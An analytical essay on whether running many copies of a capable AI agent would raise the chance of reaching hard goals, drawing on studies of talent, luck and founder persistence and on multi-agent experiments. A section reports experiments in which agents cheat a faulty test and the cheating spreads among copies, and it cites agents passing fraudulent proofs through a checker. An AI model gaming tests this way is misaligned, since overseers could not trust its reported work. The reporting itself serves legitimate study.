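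Their largest study counted the papers that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields had published in their field's top five journals over nine and a half years. The power law fitted better than the bell curve in every field, but this was a weak test. Everyone in the data had published at least one such paper, so the distribution stopped at one instead of tailing off on both sides as a bell curve does.

A reply, *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme skew may have come from the performance measures O'Boyle and Aguinis chose. It said a proper measure should, among other things, reflect people's behaviour and combine many instances of it. Publications, awards and votes are results rather than behaviour, and they also depend on editors, juries and voters.

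Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed this evidence to help charities decide how hard to search for exceptional recruits. They found that the share of the total that comes from the top 1% varies enormously:

| Measure | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Market value of startups funded by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| World income in 2005 | 21% |
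| Citations of scientists with long careers | about 7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |

Scientists are hardly more unequal than cooks in how much they produce, but they differ much more in citations, which depend on what other people choose to read. Startups are the most unequal, and a startup's product that gets slightly ahead can spread to millions of customers. Inequality seems to grow with the number of people who can use one piece of work, which fits Rosen's explanation, although better papers may also deserve more citations.

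Multiplying ability by effort doesn't produce such extremes by itself. When another contributor to the discussion of Daniel and Todd's work multiplied two traits that each vary as much as IQ scores do, the top 1% accounted for only 1.6% of the total. Luck can produce much more extreme results if its effects compound. *Talent vs Luck* (2018) simulates careers in which lucky events can double a person's capital, unlucky ones halve it, and talented people are more likely to profit from good luck. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6, but final wealth follows a power law. Over 10,000 runs, the richest person's talent averaged 0.667, and the richest person was rarely the most talented. The simulation proves that extreme success can arise without extreme talent, but it can't show how often that happens in reality, because its designers chose how much talent could affect the results.

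Luck explains only part of the inequality. Daniel and Todd distinguish differences that appear afterwards from those that someone could have predicted, and in science a good part is predictable. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict later achievement in mathematics. Olympiad scores are better evidence of ability than past citations, because teenagers have no scientific reputation that could bring them citations. Daniel and Todd still think that large, predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can spread widely, but their review made them somewhat less confident of this, and they think many of the usual arguments for it are too hasty.

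A power law describes how often very large successes occur, but even a perfectly measured one would not show how much more a more capable agent would achieve. Daniel and Todd also warn that extending the curve beyond the data is risky, because several different curves can fit the same data about equally well and then diverge sharply outside its range.

### Agents more able than any person

One view is that studies of people provide very little evidence about agents outside the human range. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts compares the gap between the least and most able humans with much larger gaps, such as that between a mouse and a human. It notes that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. IQ, for example, only ranks people against other people, so "five standard deviations above the average executive" may not describe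 a machine at all. If the human range is narrow, a trend fitted to human data could miss a threshold just above that range. In chess, for example, no world champion has ever won nearly every game against other grandmasters, but computer programs now practically never lose to people.

The opposing view is that the obstacles that limit able people will also limit any AI agent. Chess rewards ability unusually well, because both players start with the same pieces and nobody else has to agree to anything. A new car company needs customers to switch, suppliers to deliver and regulators to approve. When parliaments constrained European monarchs, the monarchs' ability had no detectable effect on their states' territory or towns, and there is no obvious reason why a more able king would have avoided those constraints. Competition can also reduce the returns to ability. A chief executive is valuable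 to a firm partly because rival firms have less able ones, and an agent doing the same job would lose that advantage if the rivals ran copies of it.

A sufficiently able agent might get around some of these obstacles, for instance by persuading the regulator or by designing a product that doesn't need approval. But this is a separate claim about what ability can do, and extrapolating linearly from data on executives doesn't support it. Because the data cover only humans, the best human record isn't a ceiling for AI, but human careers also can't be used to estimate how far above it an agent would get.

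How much greater ability would improve results probably depends on why the ablest people have failed at a given goal. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem has usually failed to find the argument, and an abler agent may find it. A drug company may already know which trial it needs to run. An abler agent could choose a better drug to test, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

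## Whether people who succeed once succeed again

Even if greater ability brings better results, the case for copying also depends on that ability working again, on new attempts and in new settings. Founders who start a second company are the nearest human counterpart to running another copy, because the same person tries again with different luck. Their records can be used to measure persistence, the tendency of people who succeeded once to do better than others on the next attempt.

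### Founders who start again

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 people who founded companies with venture capital up to 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. About three in four did not meet this standard. After adjusting for industry, year, location and the investors' experience, they estimated that founders whose previous company had succeeded had a 30.3% chance of succeeding with the next one, compared with 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders. The often-quoted figures of 20% and 18% for the last two groups come from an earlier draft, which Lerner (2010) summarised in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*.

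Previous success raised a founder's chance of success by nearly half, but seven in ten founders who had succeeded before still failed. Founders who had failed before did hardly better than first-time founders, so experience alone doesn't explain the advantage.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much founders matter. If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, the correlation between a founder's first result and the next is about 0.09, close to the gap between 30.3% and 21.8%. If luck in one venture is independent of luck in the next, that correlation equals the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between founders. A share of 9% is within the corrected range for chief executives.

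Only 708 of the founders got venture capital for another company, and they are not typical. Gompers and colleagues suspect that the very best founders are too rich or too busy to start again, and that the very worst can't raise money a second time. If so, persistence would be stronger among all founders than in these data.

### What success attracts

A founder who returns after a success also has money, contacts and a reputation. To find out how much these matter, Gompers and colleagues split each founder's first result into timing and performance relative to rivals who started in the same industry and year. As an example of timing, 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985.

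Both parts predicted later success. Founders who had started a company in a good industry and year tended to do so again, which Gompers and colleagues took as evidence that timing is a skill. But the tendency was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for both industry and year. About 60% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, and anyone who stayed in computing or biotechnology until the 1990s boom would have looked like a good judge of timing.

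Founders whose first company benefited from good timing went on to beat their direct rivals the second time, but those who beat their direct rivals the first time were no better at choosing markets later. If one general talent explained both kinds of success, each should predict the other. Gompers and colleagues think engineers, suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder who has already had a successful company, and that this support improves the next company's results.

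The same thing seems to happen to investors. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) examined 46,013 investments that venture capital firms made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. It found that for each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, though the advantage faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that had done this once were no better at doing it again. But firms with early successes got to invest in later funding rounds and alongside more partners, probably because successful investors hear about better deals.

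A person's second success therefore overstates what a copy of their ability would achieve alone. An AI agent might still get this kind of help, because all copies of a model share its name. If one copy runs a company well, customers may trust the next copy sooner, but a well-publicised failure could reduce trust in all of them.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Each founder has only one history, so nobody can see how their first company would have done with different luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running several histories of the same market side by side. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers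 used each song's popularity in this group as the measure of its quality.

The other participants also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants to one of eight "worlds" and showed them only that world's download counts, which all started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, the most popular songs appeared at the top of a single column, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

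In every world, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than when people chose independently. Which songs became hits differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares varied most across worlds.

Releasing one song into eight worlds is much like running eight copies of an agent. A very good song reliably did reasonably well, but it was not certain to become the biggest hit. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be even stronger in real markets because of advertising and critics. Social influence matters most for goals that depend on other people's choices, such as selling cars or winning an election. A mathematical proof is correct whether or not anyone likes it, so this kind of luck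 gives less reason to doubt that an able agent could repeat a success in mathematics.

### Lasting differences between scientists

A scientist may publish a hundred papers, so luck is easier to separate from lasting differences in science than in business. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, analysed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations over ten years and proposed a simple model:

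impact of a paper = Q × p

Here *Q* is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and *p* is a random number that the model draws separately for each paper. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, as one would expect if luck determines which paper does best. But luck alone could not explain why some physicists kept publishing highly cited papers, so the model also includes *Q*.

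Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances add. The variance of log *Q* was 0.21 and that of log *p* was 0.93, so *Q* accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variance in a single paper's log impact. With equal luck, a physicist whose log *Q* is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a paper whose log *p* is one standard deviation above average gets 2.6 times as many.

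A physicist with a *Q* of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the most cited one to get about 250 citations, while a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 who writes as many can expect about 30. *Q* is also stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers, and in 95% of cases the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. So scientists differ in some lasting way. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extended the model to other creative fields.

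It is less clear that *Q* measures ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected a scientist's education, university or field. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021), 1,000 simulated scientists with identical talent each publish 25 papers. They copy references from earlier papers, and are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Without the advantage for highly cited authors, the chance of this would be 0.2%.

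Reputation alone could therefore produce stars. But Simkin's simulated scientists publish all their papers at once, so the simulation can't test whether reputation would keep *Q* constant for decades. A growing reputation should raise *Q* over time, but Sinatra and colleagues found no systematic rise. Simkin also concedes that citations are not completely random, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 1% of mathematicians.

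Programmers' records show a similar mixture. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of contributions to free software by how many other packages came to depend on them. Temporary momentum from one success should make only contributions close together in a career similar in impact, whereas lasting personal differences should make even distant ones similar. In the main analysis, lasting differences explained about 25% of the variance in impact. Ibrahim and Zaki don't call this ability either, because it includes visibility and position on the platform. They are also unsure how much of the persistence in impact comes from lasting differences rather than momentum, since their estimates ranged from 18% to all of it, depending on the data and how they handled a gap in the records.

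A person's performance may also change over time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that a scientist's two most-cited papers were consecutive 1.57 times as often as chance would predict, which a constant *Q* can't explain. In their analysis, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, a period of unusually good work that typically lasted about a fifth of a career and could begin at any point. If a streak comes from finding a rich topic, copying the scientist's mind would help only until the copies had exhausted that topic.

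### Choosing the best of 1,000 founders

People usually identify exceptional founders by their results. Whoever did best on one attempt was probably lucky as well as able, and the luck will not carry over to the next, which leads to regression to the mean.

Suppose that 1,000 founders each start one company, and that skill explains 10% of the variance in results, close to the estimate from founders' repeated ventures. Skill and luck are independent and follow bell curves. The best of 1,000 results will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the correlation between skill and results, √0.10, gives:

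winner's expected skill = √0.10 × 3.24 = 1.02 standard deviations above average

That is better than about 85% of founders, so the winner is probably good but much less skilled than the best of the 1,000, whose skill would be around 3.24. The winner has a one-in-seven chance of being less skilled than the average founder.

The winner's luck doesn't carry over to the next company, so that company's expected result is √0.10 × 1.02, or 0.32 standard deviations above average, a tenth of the first company's lead. A company run by a perfect copy of the winner would have the same expected result. Averaging each founder's results over several independent companies before choosing among them would give a much better estimate of skill. The table applies Easterly and Pennings's formula for national leaders, with companies in place of years in office. Its last two columns are in standard deviations above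 the mean.

| Companies per founder | Share of the average due to skill | Winner's expected skill | Expected result of the winner's next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 53% | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 92% | 3.1 | 0.98 |

Musk has succeeded with more than one company, so a forecaster can reasonably rate his ability higher than that of someone with a single success. But his companies were not independent trials, because the earlier ones brought money and attention to the later ones. Three successes are therefore weaker evidence of ability than the second row suggests.

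An AI agent as able as a famous founder may be easier to build than the founder's results suggest, because part of those results was luck. Regression to the mean also implies that copies of the agent would achieve less, on average, than the founder did.

### Why the most extreme performers may not be the ablest

In the example above, the founder with the best result is still the best choice if you know nothing else about the founders. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the person with the best result can be a worse choice than someone with a slightly lower one when early success reinforces itself much more strongly for some people than for others. In their model, as *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains, results depend on merit and on the strength of this reinforcement, and people differ more in the reinforcement than in merit. The most extreme results then go mainly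 to people whose early luck had greatly magnified effects, while slightly less extreme results are more likely to reflect merit.

In an invented example, half of a group of founders work in steady markets and half in markets where early success snowballs. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 point in both. Luck has a standard deviation of half a point in steady markets and 5 points in snowballing ones.

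A founder with a result 2 points above average is about equally likely to come from a steady market or a snowballing one. The result implies an expected skill 1.6 points above average in a steady market but only 0.08 in a snowballing one, so the founder's expected skill across both possibilities is 0.84 points above average. A result of 10 points is practically impossible in a steady market, so nearly all founders who achieve it come from snowballing markets. Their expected skill is only 0.38 points above average, less than half the figure for founders with the smaller result.

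*A normative theory of luck* reports a similar pattern in the American singles chart, based on Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts that appeared on it between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 did no better than 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position next time, although the bigger stars presumably got more publicity. A difference in talent is only one possible reason, since public taste may also turn against an act that everyone has just heard.

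Success after a failure can be stronger evidence of ability than two successes in a row. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) considers cases where a first success brings so much help that even mediocre people usually succeed again, while those who recover from a first failure are mostly able. Suppose that half of all people are able, and that able people succeed on a first attempt 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. After a success, the chances rise to 70% for able people and 59.5% for the rest. After a failure, they fall to 50% and 5%. Someone who succeeds twice then has a 64% chance of being able, compared with 87% for someone who fails and then succeeds.

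Denrell and colleagues found signs of this in data from Music Lab, the experiment with 48 songs. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality. Canadian ice hockey players who reached the top professional league without being selected for the junior league also scored more points than those who had been selected.

Longer records don't always separate skill from luck. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that when an organisation repeatedly removes its worst performers, the average skill of those who remain can rise at first and then fall. This can happen if luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous, because one huge stroke of luck can then keep a mediocre person from being removed for many rounds.

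### Choosing which agent to copy

Anyone choosing a person to imitate should therefore look for a record of many separate attempts, compare it with the records of others in the same field, and discount successes that earlier fame made easier. Scientists often have long enough records for this, but few founders do, so able scientists are easier to identify than able founders.

An AI model's skill is easier still to judge, because its developer can test it many times before deploying it, which no investor can do with a founder. If a developer gave each candidate model a hundred independent tasks, and skill explained 10% of the variance in each result, the last row of the table would apply. The model with the best average would very probably be among the most skilled. The developer could also reset each model between tasks, so that success on one brought no extra money or help on the next.

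Testing works only if the tasks resemble the goal. A hundred day-long programming tasks are little evidence of whether a model can build a car company over ten years, and nobody can run that project a hundred times in advance. Averaging also can't remove an advantage that affects every test. Tasks that closely resemble the model's training data would inflate all hundred scores, much as lasting luck can inflate a chief executive's whole record.

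Finding the most capable agent also doesn't make success reliable. Even for the winner in the table's last row, the expected next result is only about one standard deviation above the mean. Raising its chances further would take much greater ability, more attempts, or a goal that depends less on luck.

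## What more copies add to the chance of success

An owner who can run one able agent can usually run thirty, and one of the thirty may reach a goal that a single copy would probably miss. How much this helps depends on what it means for the copies to succeed:

- At least one copy reaches the goal. This is enough for a mathematical theorem, since nobody needs a second proof.
- Most copies reach it. A firm that puts a copy in charge of each of its factories needs this.
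- The copies reach it together, as an organisation in which each does part of the work.

### Independent attempts

Suppose that each copy has a chance *p* of reaching the goal and that one copy's result has no bearing on another's. A copy fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* copies fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1 and there are 30 copies, the chance that all fail is 0.9^30, or 0.042, so the chance of at least one success is about 96%. Copying therefore makes at least one success likely, as the argument for it requires. But on average only three of the thirty succeed, and the chance that more than half do is about one in 270 million, so an owner who needs most copies to work gains nothing from running more of them.

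### When copies share their fate

Copies of one model have the same weights, so if a goal requires something the model can't do, every copy fails. Correlated failure means that copies fail together because they share a weakness or face the same obstacle. A correlation of 0 means the copies' results are independent, and 1 means they all succeed or all fail.

The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It draws a single chance of success for the whole group from a curve between 0 and 1, and then lets each copy try independently with that chance. If the average chance is *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, then after *k* copies have failed:

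chance that the next copy succeeds = *p*(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *kρ*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this simplifies to 0.1 / (*k* + 1). The first copy has a 10% chance. If all earlier copies have failed, the second has a 5% chance, the third 3.3% and the thirtieth 0.33%, because each failure is evidence that the model can't achieve the goal. The chance that all thirty fail is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.967 × … × 0.997, or about 0.66, so the chance of at least one success is about 34%.

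| Correlation between copies | 30 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Thirty copies average three successes in every row. Correlation changes only how the successes are spread, with more groups having none and more having many. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that more than half of the thirty copies succeed is 7.5%, far higher than if they were independent.

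The correlation alone doesn't determine the chance that at least one copy succeeds. Suppose each copy has a 55% chance of success on 18% of goals and no chance on the rest. The average chance is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one success is now only 18%, whether there are thirty copies or a million.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the general rule for copies that work separately:

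correlation = variance of the chance of success across tasks / (average chance × (1 − average chance))

Copies can have highly correlated results without communicating, because some tasks suit the model and others don't. However many copies run, the chance of at least one success can't exceed the share of tasks on which a single copy has any chance. A forecaster who gives an agent a 10% chance of success should say whether the uncertainty is about luck or about the agent's ability. More copies help a great deal if the agent can certainly do the job but succeeds in only one attempt in ten, and they don't help if there is a 90% chance that the job is beyond it.

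Fortuna and Bertalanič also measured this, using teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time on average. If the copies' results had been independent, at least one of thirty would almost always have been right, but this happened only 54% of the time. Newer models would score far higher, especially since most of the models tested had to answer before reasoning. Still, the result shows that the formula for independent attempts can greatly overestimate the chance that at least one copy succeeds.

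### Recognising the attempt that worked

Extra copies are of little use unless someone can tell which of their answers is right. Voting among the thirty copies gained almost nothing over a single copy, because a vote picks the answer the model gives most often. On rough numerical estimates, at least one of the thirty came within a factor of ten of the accepted answer 57% of the time. The average of all thirty estimates came that close only 33% of the time, compared with 32% for one copy. Most of the error came from biases that all the copies shared, which averaging can't remove.

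Accuracy on the school problems rose by 26.5 percentage points when two copies could see each other's answers and revise their own, and by 26.6 points when 30 copies could. The benefit therefore probably came mostly from the chance to think again.

Some goals are easy to check accurately. A computer can verify a formal proof, and anyone can see whether a locked door has opened. Testing thirty business plans, however, may take years and require starting thirty companies. It is unclear whether AI models can pick out the best proposals themselves, and the evidence for research proposals is discouraging. An automatic check can also miss cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that got fraudulent proofs past the program checking them.

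### Chains, single prizes and spent chances

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 necessary steps with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. An organisation of 20 such copies, each responsible for one essential part, has the same chance of success if their failures are independent. Correlation helps in this case, because if all 20 parts succeeded or failed together, the organisation would succeed 95% of the time.

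Copies can help with a chain of steps in two ways. If three copies each attempt the whole project independently, the chance that at least one completes it is 74%. If instead a second copy retries any step the first gets wrong, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole project 95% of the time, for only about 5% more work. But retrying works only if someone notices the error at once and can undo it. An agent can delete bad code and start again, but it can't take back an offer a supplier has accepted.

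If thirty copies each try to dominate the same car market, at most one can succeed, so their average chance of success can't exceed one in thirty. Someone who owns all thirty might not mind which one wins, but rival owners running the same model would. Patel's hundred founders largely avoid this problem because each enters a different industry.

The formula for independent attempts also assumes that a failure leaves the next copy's chances unchanged. Failures often use something up, such as the investors' money, a regulator's patience or the element of surprise. A bank that detects one break-in will fix the vulnerability before the next copy tries it. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance and each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth, to 8%, then 6.4% and so on. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is about 40%.

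Copies can also get in one another's way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. The agents couldn't coordinate, so they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### How alike the copies are

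Two copies don't behave identically, because language models generate text partly at random and small early differences can lead to different plans. How much another copy adds to the chance of success depends partly on how different those plans are.

*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compared AI and human researchers on identical data. In an earlier project, 164 human teams had tested six claims about how trading in European stock-index futures changed over time. Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions and a description of the data, ran it 158 times, and applied the code it wrote to the same trades. On the two claims they examined most closely, all 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend, compared with only about 35% of the human teams. Most of the other teams averaged relative changes. About a third of the human teams removed or capped extreme values, but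 none of the AI runs did.

The final estimates were less uniform than these choices suggest. The middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates on three of the six claims, the same range on one and a wider range on two. When Huang and colleagues recalculated every estimate from the main choices alone, the AI range was narrower on all six. A shared choice can still be a good one. All 158 runs used a straight-line trend, which avoided a bias that arises when researchers average daily changes.

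A similar experiment with Anthropic's models suggests that much of the variety lies between models. In Gao and Xiao (2026), *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents tested six claims about trading in an American stock fund. Of the agents running one Claude model, 87% measured market efficiency with the same method, while every agent running another Claude model used a different method. All 150 fitted the same kind of trend, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. When asked whether trading volume had grown, 40% of the Claude agents counted shares and the rest mostly counted dollars, which gave the opposite answer. Of 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 counted shares.

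Anthropic has seen similar conformity in open-ended work. In one experiment, 30 agents that started at the same moment each had to name a new branch of a shared program, and 18 chose the same name. In another, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

If copies of a model make similar plans, they can all fail at the same step because the model can't carry it out. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs in which agents entered past machine-learning competitions and won a medal if they scored well enough against the human entrants. Agents whose first five ideas involved a wider range of methods won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation alone proves little, because the runs fell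 into two clusters and the stronger models may have been better at everything, including thinking of different methods.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they changed the instructions of one model, DeepSeek R1, so that it proposed similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one version of the agent's software and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another. About half of the fall came from two competitions in which the agents kept trying to train the same language model and running out of time. Agents with the usual instructions sometimes made the same mistake, but they also tried other approaches. The experiment varied the ideas within each run rather than across copies, but the same problem applies to copies, because they will all fail if they all choose a plan they can't execute.

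### How cheating spreads

Copies can also become more correlated as they work, if they can see what the others are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer the faulty test required.

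Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record included a dishonest submission that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied it when the record listed it as accepted, but only 68% did when the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the decision. So the agents seem to have taken acceptance partly as permission. But the record also contained working code, which may be why so many copied the cheat even after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

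Copies can make the same error without seeing one another's work if their instructions all contain something that prompts it. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who were not told this and worked in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still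 cheated after being warned.

The behaviour wasn't universal and didn't always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on the next problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The experiments therefore leave it unclear how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use. But they show that one copy's chance of failing can depend heavily on what the others have done, so testing a model alone can badly underestimate how often a team of its copies will fail together.

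### What a team of copies can do

A shared record can also spread good methods. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately had found 21 with about a quarter as much computing, but they had searched only the core of each program. Within the core, the two approaches were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team mainly found different flaws rather than finding the same ones with less computing.

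Searching for flaws suits copies well because the work divides easily, one agent's failure doesn't stop another from finding something, and thirty different flaws are worth more than one. Results were much worse when agents depended on one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad, whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive. Some newer models avoided conflicts over shared files, mainly because they hardly worked together. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, shared files and still got most of its changes accepted, so coordination may improve.

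Teams also have trouble combining what their members know. In another experiment, four agents each held different facts about a decision, and they had to combine those facts to see the best option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose that option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose it almost every time. An owner can often avoid this problem by giving every copy the same information, though that also makes the copies more alike.

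An owner can duplicate an AI agent partway through its work, with everything it has learned so far, which gives copies a large advantage over human colleagues. If one of thirty copies finds a way to repair a machine, the owner can start thirty more from that point. When a goal recurs, one copy's success can thus let most copies succeed next time. A human firm has to write the method down and train people, and some of the knowledge gets lost. But duplication doesn't reproduce lucky circumstances, such as a customer who happened to be in a hurry.

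Sharing works best when the copies can tell which methods are worth sharing. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the agents eventually saw the five top-rated reports, and many then changed their methods to match. But when measuring trading volume, 87% of those who had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to counting dollars. They were imitating the reports, and nothing in their analysis justified the change. An owner could avoid this by keeping copies apart while they explore and sharing only what has passed a reliable check. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed tests the agents can't see.

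### Making the copies different

An owner can also deliberately make copies less alike. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent agent. They reason that a diverse group tries more approaches, is slower to settle on an attractive mistake, and can have some members check the evidence while others pursue long shots.

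After an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, most researchers spent decades making the attractive mistake of blaming excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. A hundred copies of the best ulcer researcher of 1960 might all have studied acid.

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary agents. The simplest is to increase how randomly a model chooses its words. The second is to give copies different perspectives through their instructions, for example by telling one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The most fundamental is to use models with different training data or designs. They doubt that one model playing several roles is enough, because a critic that shares the author's gaps in knowledge will miss the author's errors.

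Experiments suggest that each kind of variation can help:

- **Instructions.** *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways of getting more varied product ideas from an older model, GPT-4o. Running many separate sessions that gave one idea each made the ideas much more alike. Asking the model to draft a set of ideas and then make them more different increased variety, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.
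- **Instructions and models together.** In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers varied both the model and the framing of its task, and the AI analysts frequently reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis.
- **Models, instructions and tools.** Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

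Much of Singer and Garzino Demo's case rests on human science and mathematical models of it, and tests with AI give more mixed results. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams did better than their average member, but no better than their best member on problems with one right answer. On rough numerical estimates, where different models' biases can partly cancel out, a mixed team beat all its members. Yang and colleagues' results look more favourable partly because some compare a mixed team with the average of its models, which is easier to beat than the best one. More capable models may also need more deliberate variation, since *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that extra samples from stronger models add less and less variety.

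Whether to replace some copies of the best model with a weaker one depends on how differently the two fail. The thirty copies with an average chance of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 have a 34% chance of at least one success. If the owner replaces fifteen of them with copies of a model half as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 40% if the two models' failures are unrelated. It falls to 29% if the weaker model can succeed only where the stronger one already has. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because they learn from much of the same text and face the same obstacles.

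## How AI agents have done when given hard goals

Researchers have begun to give AI agents whole goals, such as running a company at a profit, instead of single tasks. These trials test the argument for copying more directly than any study of people can. Most use simulated companies, which researchers can restart as often as they like, but a few use real customers and money.

### A simulated start-up

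*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each run starts with no customers and $1 million in cash, and it ends early if the cash runs out. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer these from sales records and a simulated social media feed. Product development takes weeks to show results, and a competitor keeps raising the quality that customers expect.

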